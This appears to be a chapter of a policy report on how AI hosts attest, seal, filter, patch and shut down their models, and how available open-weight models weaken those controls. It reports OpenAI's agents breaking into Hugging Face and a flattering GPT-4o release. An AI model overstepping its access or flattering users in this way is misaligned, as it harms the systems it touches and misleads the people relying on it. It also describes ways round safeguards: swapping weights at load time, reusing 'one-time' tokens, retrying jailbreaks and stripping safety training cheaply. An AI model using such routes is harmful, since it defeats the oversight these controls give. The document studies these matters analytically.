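A measurement identifies software but does not show what the software does. To test how much this matters, Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, built a small imitation of Apple's system for processing photographs. One program converted each photograph and returned it. A second did the same but kept a gradient, the set of adjustments that would make a model fit that photograph better. The log contained both programs, so the client accepted both, and they returned identical files for all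 27 photographs. From the roughly 48 kilobytes the second program kept, the researchers could reconstruct the 64-by-64-pixel image almost perfectly.

The experiment did not test Apple's own servers, and the paper doesn't claim that Apple trains on photographs. The two programs also had different measurements, so anyone who studied the second one could have found the extra code. The experiment shows that a phone's automatic check accepts whatever is on the list, and that the protection depends on people reading the software.

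Apple makes that reading difficult. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that the company publishes only part of its source code and doesn't offer reproducible builds, which would let outsiders compile the source and confirm that they get the same program. Outsiders have to take the finished programs apart instead.

Weights are even harder to inspect. A measurement would show that they had changed, even if only one number among billions was different, but not what the change did. When Naseh and colleagues trained a model to censor answers about Taiwan, its scores on ordinary tests hardly changed. Its measurement would have changed, but it would also have changed if the training had only improved the model's arithmetic.

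To learn more, people have to query both versions. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes research tools that let them run its server software with demonstration models. To query the real model freely, Dittmar and colleagues had to switch off security protections on a Mac. They concluded that the model stayed the same from December 2025 to early March 2026, although Apple had announced a new one in January. A developer could let outsiders check its patches by keeping each old version running for a few months so that testers could compare it with the new one.

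The log also has to cover everything that affects the answers. A contents list of Apple's security guide, copied by the website ConductAtlas, includes settings and downloaded files that can change how a server behaves while running. For a chatbot, the log would have to include the system prompt, because editing it was enough to make Grok talk about South Africa. The weights also need checking at the right moment, because measuring the stored file beforehand would miss a swap made as the server loads them. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) describes such an attack, which the security firm developed itself.

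Users still have to trust the companies that make the hardware and its keys. In the conference talk *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2025), Jonathan Mortensen, whose company sells a similar service, explains that an attestation would be worthless if Apple had generated the keys badly or put the same key in every server. Apple has an outside observer monitor its hardware checks. Ernst & Young has also examined Apple's controls over server setup for the year to April 2026, in a report that Apple (2026) published.

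In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA, Intel and Google chips. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple keeps a tamper-evident ledger of these machines and that, for parts that could leak data, attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers. Apple alone still approves the software. Relying on more than one manufacturer makes a dishonest one less dangerous, but it adds components that could have flaws. A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, reports that Trail of Bits found eight serious flaws in a similar system at WhatsApp, each of which let a server pass attestation with an incomplete measurement.

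### Sealed servers and what they hide

Apple also designed the same servers to limit monitoring. A server has to decrypt a request for the model to answer it, so Apple tries to keep its own staff from reading the text there. The servers have no remote login or general logging, and the only monitoring data that can leave them is performance measurements Apple has specified in advance. Each restart changes the key that encrypts the disk, which makes anything left there unreadable.

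Other companies are also working on sealed processing. When Google first released Private AI Compute, it relied on an external auditor's check of the design and promised further attestation later. Until that arrives, users have to trust the auditor and Google's statement that it runs the design the auditor checked. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes the model's owner, the user and the company running the servers. Sealing can protect any of them from the others, so a developer could use it to hide its weights from a cloud company while still reading every message.

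Apple also separates people's identities from their requests. A phone identifies itself to Apple and receives a pass. It presents the pass, through the relay, to a second service, which issues a batch of one-time tokens for sending requests. Apple signs the passes and tokens so that it cannot later match them to the person who received them. Mortensen compares this to an arcade, where a machine accepts a coin with no record of who bought it.

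No investigator on such a service could look back over two weeks of conversations and notice that thousands of dating profiles belonged to one studio. Anthropic mapped the GTG-1002 espionage campaign and warned its victims using information that a sealed host would not have. The host also couldn't collect the jailbreaks that had worked, which are its best examples for retraining a filter.

A filter can still run inside the sealed server and block individual requests. Rate limits are also possible, since Apple can restrict how many tokens it issues for each pass. With a cap of 100 requests a day, trying 500 variations of a jailbreak would take five days. But a cap does little against an organisation with many accounts. The accounts through which Moonshot resold Claude averaged fewer than six requests a day each. A cap low enough to stop such reselling would make the service useless to ordinary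 customers.

Apple issues passes for particular devices, so thousands of passes should be expensive to obtain. But Dittmar and colleagues copied passes and tokens from one Mac to another, and the service accepted them. They also used a "one-time" token between two and five times, which would let a user with a cap of 100 requests make as many as 500.

In principle, a developer can block a person for misconduct without learning who they are. The sealed server receives the pass along with the request, so software there could recognise serious abuse and report the pass for blocking. Apple designed its system with this in mind but had not implemented such blocking when Dittmar and colleagues studied the system. They also found that the server accepted passes whose signatures they had replaced with zeros, an oversight that could help an abuser get round future blocks. Even a working block would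 last only until the abuser obtained another pass.

Apple still knows whom it gives passes to, so a government could order it to refuse one to a named person, such as Karim Khan, even though its servers are sealed. The June 2026 order against foreign nationals also depended on who people were. Sealing the servers mainly prevents the host from cutting people off for what they type, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. Limiting what the host asks at registration would protect people from coercion based on nationality better than sealing its servers would.

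Sealed processing suits Apple's Private Cloud Compute because Apple doesn't charge for the service and mostly uses it for narrow tasks, so it has little need to bill or investigate individuals. Mortensen notes that a host with paying customers would struggle to charge each one for the exact amount used, though it could sell tokens in advance. Engineers would also lose many of their usual ways of finding faults. A host could offer sealed processing on models that can do limited harm and keep logs for its most capable ones, much as Anthropic's 30-day storage rule covers only its most capable models.

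### Published rules for filters

A host could publish a list of banned subjects, promise to block nothing else, and name the relevant entry whenever it blocks a request. If the filter blocked the engineer's question about how an attacker might get past her login page, she would see that it did so under the entry on breaking into computer systems. She could then appeal, reword the question or use another model.

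A closed list of filtered subjects need not delay the work described in *Rapid Response*. When attackers find a new way to ask about nerve agents, the host can retrain its filter within hours because the subject is already on the list. Only adding a new subject would require a formal change, with an announcement and perhaps the consent of an outside body. For a sudden threat, the host could add a temporary entry that would expire after two weeks unless the outside body approved it.

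The published list of filtered categories has to be specific, because a category such as "territorial-sovereignty misinformation", which Sangfor added to its filter, would still be censorship if it were published. One way to exclude such entries is to require experts from several countries to agree that the information would help someone cause physical damage or break into a system. People could still disagree about cybersecurity entries, but the rule would be hard to stretch to criticism of a central bank.

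Users would also have to trust that the filter follows the list. On a service with a public log, researchers could inspect the program to see whether it sends a notice after every block. They couldn't tell from the program which subjects the classifier had learned to flag, because that depends on the classifier's weights. They would have to test the classifier with thousands of harmless questions, including political ones, and repeat the tests after each update.

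Notices about filtering help attackers as well as honest users, which was Anthropic's reason for hiding Fable 5's weakened answers. A host could refuse a request immediately and send the explanation a day later. An attacker who needed 20 successive explanations to find a gap would wait almost three weeks, while a scientist blocked by mistake would still learn why. The host could also publish the filtered subjects but not the classifier's threshold or training examples.

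The promise would have to cover trained refusals as well as filters, and breaches of that part would be harder to detect.

### Several keys for a shutdown

A host can divide control of a shutdown by programming its servers to shut down the model only if enough keyholders have signed the order. The keyholders might be the developer's safety team, its cloud provider, a regulator, an outside auditor and a representative of large customers. Requiring more signatures makes misuse harder but slows a justified shutdown.

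The example in the table assumes five keyholders, each with a 10% chance of giving in to improper pressure and, in a real emergency, an 80% chance of responding within half an hour and agreeing to the shutdown.

| Signatures needed | Chance that pressure produces a shutdown | Chance of a shutdown within half an hour in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 99% |
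| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 94% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 33% |

Based on these figures, requiring three signatures looks like a good compromise, but the calculation assumes the keyholders are independent. If all five work for the developer, or live under one government, the same pressure could influence them all. Keyholders in different countries would be less vulnerable to this but probably slower to reach.

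The number of signatures required can also depend on how long the shutdown lasts. Any one keyholder might be able to stop the model for 24 hours, with three needed to extend the stop. A mistake or a malicious order would interrupt service for a day at most, provided that the same person couldn't immediately issue another. The keyholders could agree in advance to restore the same version for everyone unless three of them approve a specific repair.

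Requiring two signatures could also protect patches. The person who edited Grok's prompt in May 2025 bypassed xAI's review, which was a company procedure. If the servers had rejected any prompt without two signatures, that person would have needed an accomplice or a stolen key.

### Buterin's all-or-nothing pause

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a more ambitious form of shared control in his January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*. According to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, the essay describes two strategies, which are legal liability for those who build, supply and use AI, and a worldwide "soft pause" on industrial computing hardware. The pause would give people more time to respond in a crisis by cutting the computing power available for AI.

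Under the proposal, each large AI chip would contain a component that let it keep running only if it received new signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would not name any device, so a set that worked on one chip would work on all of them, and nobody could stop one country's data centres while letting another's continue.

Because all three bodies have to sign, any one of them could stop the chips by refusing. The design therefore prevents a selective pause better than a needless one. Still, a body that refused to sign would also stop its own supporters' data centres, which gives it a reason not to carry out such a threat.

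Buterin's proposal applies to chips rather than a developer's service, and it doesn't require knowing which model a chip is running or who is using it. Suppose a host adopted the same principle, so that its servers needed a weekly signature to keep running each model and the signature couldn't specify a customer or country. Nobody could then use the shutdown keys to end service only for foreigners, but the host could still do so through its account check. Extending the all-or-nothing rule to accounts would rule out all user cutoffs, including bans like those on GTG-1002.

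The all-or-nothing rule is more useful for patches and filters, where a host rarely has a good reason to treat people differently in secret. A host can come close to the rule for patches by keeping a public log and using servers that can't identify the user. It could do the same for filters by applying one list to everybody and publishing any exceptions, such as those for approved security teams. For shutdowns, the rule would forbid any staggered restart, including one that restored service to hospitals first.

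### Government orders to remove a limit

Any of these limits can fail if a government orders the company to remove it. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted. According to a correction in the written version of Mortensen's talk, OpenAI said the order did not cover its business and education services or customers with zero data retention, and the obligation to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. Until then, OpenAI could not keep its usual promise to delete the covered chats. The exemption for customers whose data OpenAI never stored suggests that a technical limit may withstand an order better than a promise does, but business customers were also exempt, so storage was not the only consideration.

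Suppose a government ordered Apple to keep copies of what people send to Private Cloud Compute. If the system works as Apple describes, Apple's staff couldn't just change a retention setting. They would have to write new server software, approve it and add it to the log before any iPhone would send it a request. Anthropic, by contrast, took Fable 5 offline less than five hours after receiving the June order. The extra time needed to change the software could let a company ask a court to suspend the order, and the log entry would give outsiders something to investigate even if the order forbade Apple to discuss it.

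The log entry might not attract much attention, because Apple adds new versions routinely and can wait up to 90 days to publish the software. Apple also writes the iPhone software that checks the log, so a government could order Apple to weaken the check. That would leave evidence on people's phones, but somebody would have to look for it. Exposing an order therefore depends largely on independent researchers who examine every release, and a government can discourage them by threatening prosecution or persuading companies to restrict access.

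Dividing shutdown keys among countries offers similar protection. If a shutdown needed signatures from three of five keyholders, and no country had more than two of them, no government could force a shutdown through its own keyholders alone. A government could still order the data centres on its territory to cut the power, but they would have to comply publicly, and servers elsewhere could keep running.

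## How much the controls protect when other models are available

A developer's controls apply only to its own model. Someone banned by one host can try another, or run an open-weight model without a host. The protection a control gives therefore depends partly on what blocked people do next.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of an open-weight model as the extent to which it increases harm from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. If a model repeats a dangerous fact about a virus that is already on Wikipedia, its marginal risk is close to zero.

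Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, then describes how much of the harm already happens and what defends against it. Next she looks for evidence that the model adds to the harm, considers how easily the defences could adapt, and states her assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

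A February 2024 analysis found that the marginal risk from using models to search for software vulnerabilities was low, because attackers had long automated such searches and defenders could use the same models on systems they knew better. That finding assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders, which is much less certain now. The analysis found a higher marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could retrain an open image generator to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop, and people had already suffered as a result.

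A ban reduces harm only if the banned user doesn't cause the same harm by other means. Suppose people make 1,000 equally harmful attempts to misuse a hosted model and the developer's bans stop 900 of them. If 80% of those 900 then succeed on an equally good model, only 180 fail. Harm falls by 18%, although the developer can truthfully report that it stopped 90% of attempts.

In general, the fall in harm is the share of attempts stopped × (1 − the share of blocked people who switch × the substitute's usefulness relative to the original). The table keeps the share stopped by the ban at 90% and changes the other two numbers.

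| Blocked people who switch | Usefulness of the substitute | Fall in harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| 20% | Half | 81% |
| 40% | Equal | 54% |
| 80% | Half | 54% |
| 80% | Equal | 18% |

These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to find because ban totals don't show where banned users went. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also lists how much risk open-weight models add beyond that of closed ones as an unsettled question. Researchers have better measurements of how good the substitutes are.

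### How far behind the open models are

Open-weight models matter most as substitutes because their developers can't ban anybody from using them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, that these models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed models, depending on the task. Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months in October 2025, and in May 2026 it reported an average of four months since January. The May figure uses an index that combines many tests into one score, on which the open models were eight points behind, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

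The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skills separately in July 2026. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Zhipu (Z.ai)'s GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real network would probably be harder to attack.

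GLM-5.2 came out while the US government was still holding back Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported excitement that the model could match Claude Opus 4.8 at agentic work. In July, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

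Its successor, GLM-5.3, led the open-weight models on Epoch AI's hacking index on 16 October 2026, according to Epoch's *Open-weight models*. Closed models had reached the same score six to seven months earlier. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the two results don't show that the gap has widened since July.

These estimates could all be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. If that held for Epoch's May figure, the real gap would be closer to eight months than four. The gap also varies by subject. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model in August 2025 on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting.

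### What a few months buy

AISI describes the gap as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models may find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the Firefox team fixed, in a single release, 271 bugs the model had found. Other projects patched more slowly. By late May 2026 Anthropic had reported 1,596 bugs to 281 open-source projects, which had patched 97 of them, about 6%. Most of the bugs were not working exploits, but someone still had to assess each one. Krikorian concluded that people to sort and fix bugs were scarcer than tools to find them. Four months' notice helps a browser company with a security team much more than it helps volunteers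 who can't get through the reports they already have.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because the changed code shows where the weakness was. In a study dated 29 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working exploits before users had received the updates, at about $1,000 per release. Defenders who use their head start to find more bugs therefore need to deliver the fixes faster too.

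Open models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, also quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A hospital that updates its software twice a year could go through a four-month gap without installing any fixes.

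### What substitutes do to each power

When the aim is to prevent misuse, the availability of other models weakens user cutoff more than it weakens the other controls. A banned user still has the same goal and now has a reason to look elsewhere. The espionage group GTG-1002, for example, could presumably have connected its hacking tools to another model after some extra work. Any warnings the developer gives to victims remain useful even if the attackers switch models.

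A ban protects more when the model is well ahead of its rivals, as Mythos 5 was in June 2026, because the substitutes are less useful. It would also protect more if several hosts banned the same people. In the example above, cutting the share who switch from 80% to 40% would triple the benefit of the ban. Shared bans would stop people moving between hosted models, but they could still download an open one. If hosts shared a blocklist, anyone listed by mistake would be banned by all of them.

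How much a filter protects depends on how far the model is ahead of other available models on the subject. If anyone can get the same answer from a downloaded model, a filter mostly inconveniences harmless people. Anthropic found after the Fable 5 suspension that even its smallest model could write the exploit that had caused the alarm. Blocking an engineer's question about how attackers might get past her login page would protect almost nobody. If the model is several months ahead, a filter can keep some answers out of reach for those months.

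A developer could therefore review its filters as open models improve, and relax those that restrict abilities people can get from a downloaded model. It would need to be careful about relying on a single test. A high score on written questions, such as gpt-oss-120b's biology result in August 2025, doesn't show that somebody could make a weapon with the model's help, so it isn't enough to conclude that filters on closed models no longer serve much purpose. Those filters might also still stop a novice who asks a familiar chatbot and never learns to run another model.

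Patching protects much more when the model itself is at fault and the harm falls on its users. Most people who used the flattering version of GPT-4o had not sought flattery, so few had a reason to look for another flattering model after the rollback. In the formula, the share who switch to continue the harm is close to zero.

Such a fix also becomes more valuable as more applications depend on the same model. Kapoor and colleagues warn that this dependence can make many products fail together, comparing it to the security flaws in Intel and ARM processors that put a huge number of computers at risk at once. A host can fix the shared model for all its customers in one update. But people stopped by a jailbreak patch wanted the answer and can look for it in another model, so other models weaken that patch as much as they would weaken a filter on the same subject.

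A global shutdown can stop harm that no user intended, because no user will try to continue it with another model. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, no customer wanted to continue the attack with another company's model. Shutting down a public model that damages its customers' work may prevent less harm, because those customers will move to a rival that may have the same fault. If the faulty model destroys files in one task out of 1,000 and the rival does so in one out of 5,000, moving every customer cuts the damage by 80%. If the rival is equally faulty, the shutdown interrupts customers' work without reducing the damage.

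Different models could plausibly share a fault, since developers train their models in similar ways and some train on the answers of a competitor's model. Before a shutdown, or immediately after one in an emergency, someone should run the test that found the fault on the models customers are likely to use instead. A shutdown over misuse effectively cuts off every user, including defenders, and the misusers can switch to another model.

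### Whether friction is worth having

Krikorian objected to the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, arguing that an export control works only on something that exists in one place and that comparable abilities were appearing elsewhere. AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. Moonshot AI and Zhipu released new open models around the time of the order. Krikorian granted that the order could buy some useful "friction and time", but said that friction was not the same as safety. He thought the government should have worried about the neglected code that important systems run on, which Mythos could help repair.

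He added that none of this proved the other models equal to Mythos, and the later tests support that caution. GPT-5.5 came close in AISI's simulation, but it was a hosted model whose developer had its own controls. Among the open models, GLM-5.2 was closer to Claude models from the previous winter than to Mythos. The suspension therefore probably kept attackers from some abilities that they couldn't yet get from a downloadable model. It also kept those abilities from people fixing software, and Mozilla, Krikorian's employer, had been among the main beneficiaries.

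Toh and Jain argue for keeping the weights of the most capable models private from the start. They propose three tiers of access. Small models for learning could have open weights, models for research and business would face more checks as they become more capable, and organisations would have to be vetted to use frontier models, whose weights would stay private. A regulator or standards body would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes where people use it, and its purpose and safety record. The highest of these ratings would decide the tier, so a homework tutor with frontier abilities would go in the top tier.

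Their main reason is that safety tests on a published model reveal little about the versions other people make from it. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200. People can make further versions from each modified copy, and nobody has to test any of them.

Toh and Jain concede that weights leak and that some developers will publish regardless. Their system would make spreading frontier models harder and less common, but would not end it. Krikorian could accept much of that description, though he was objecting to the withdrawal of a model already in use. The dispute is largely about how much the added difficulty is worth. That also depends on other developers because, as Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

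Supporters of friction can reply that it deters people with little skill or patience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats removing a model from download sites as a significant barrier to many casual misusers. However, getting an open model to cooperate takes little effort. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got round this by asking again. Running the simulated network attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the older Claude models.

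Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. They divide potential misusers into four groups, from ordinary users who depend on ready-made tools to organisations with resources like a developer's.

The difficulty of switching models can reduce the number of successful misuse attempts far more than it reduces harm. Suppose 1,000 casual misusers each cause one unit of harm and 100 skilled ones each cause 50. A ban stops 90% of both groups, but 30% of the casual users it stops and 90% of the skilled ones switch to an equally capable model. The number of successful attempts falls by 58%, but harm falls by only 18%. A ban would prevent a much larger share of the harm from fake sexual images, where casual users can do much of the damage.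 It would also prevent a larger share of the harm from biological weapons if the main fear were that a model might make a novice dangerous.

When developers judge a model's risk by comparing it with models already available, each release changes the comparison for the next one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares OpenAI's gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with OpenAI's own closed o3. Once OpenAI had published gpt-oss, the next developer could include it in the comparison. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can build up this way. If each of ten releases raised the total risk by 5%, none would look alarming on its own, but together they would raise it by 63%. Hosts can make the same mistake with filters if each one drops a filter because users could get the answer elsewhere, until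 no host blocks it.

Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Zhipu, propose matching precautions to a model's position relative to the closed frontier, with the lightest for models well below it. This saves effort on harmless releases, but a developer six months behind has an interest in judging its model to be well below the frontier. Zhipu did take precautions with GLM-5.3. It first let vetted security partners test the model, then offered it as a hosted service, and published the weights after completing its safety checks. During the hosted stage, Zhipu could still have patched or withdrawn the model, and defenders had a little longer to prepare.
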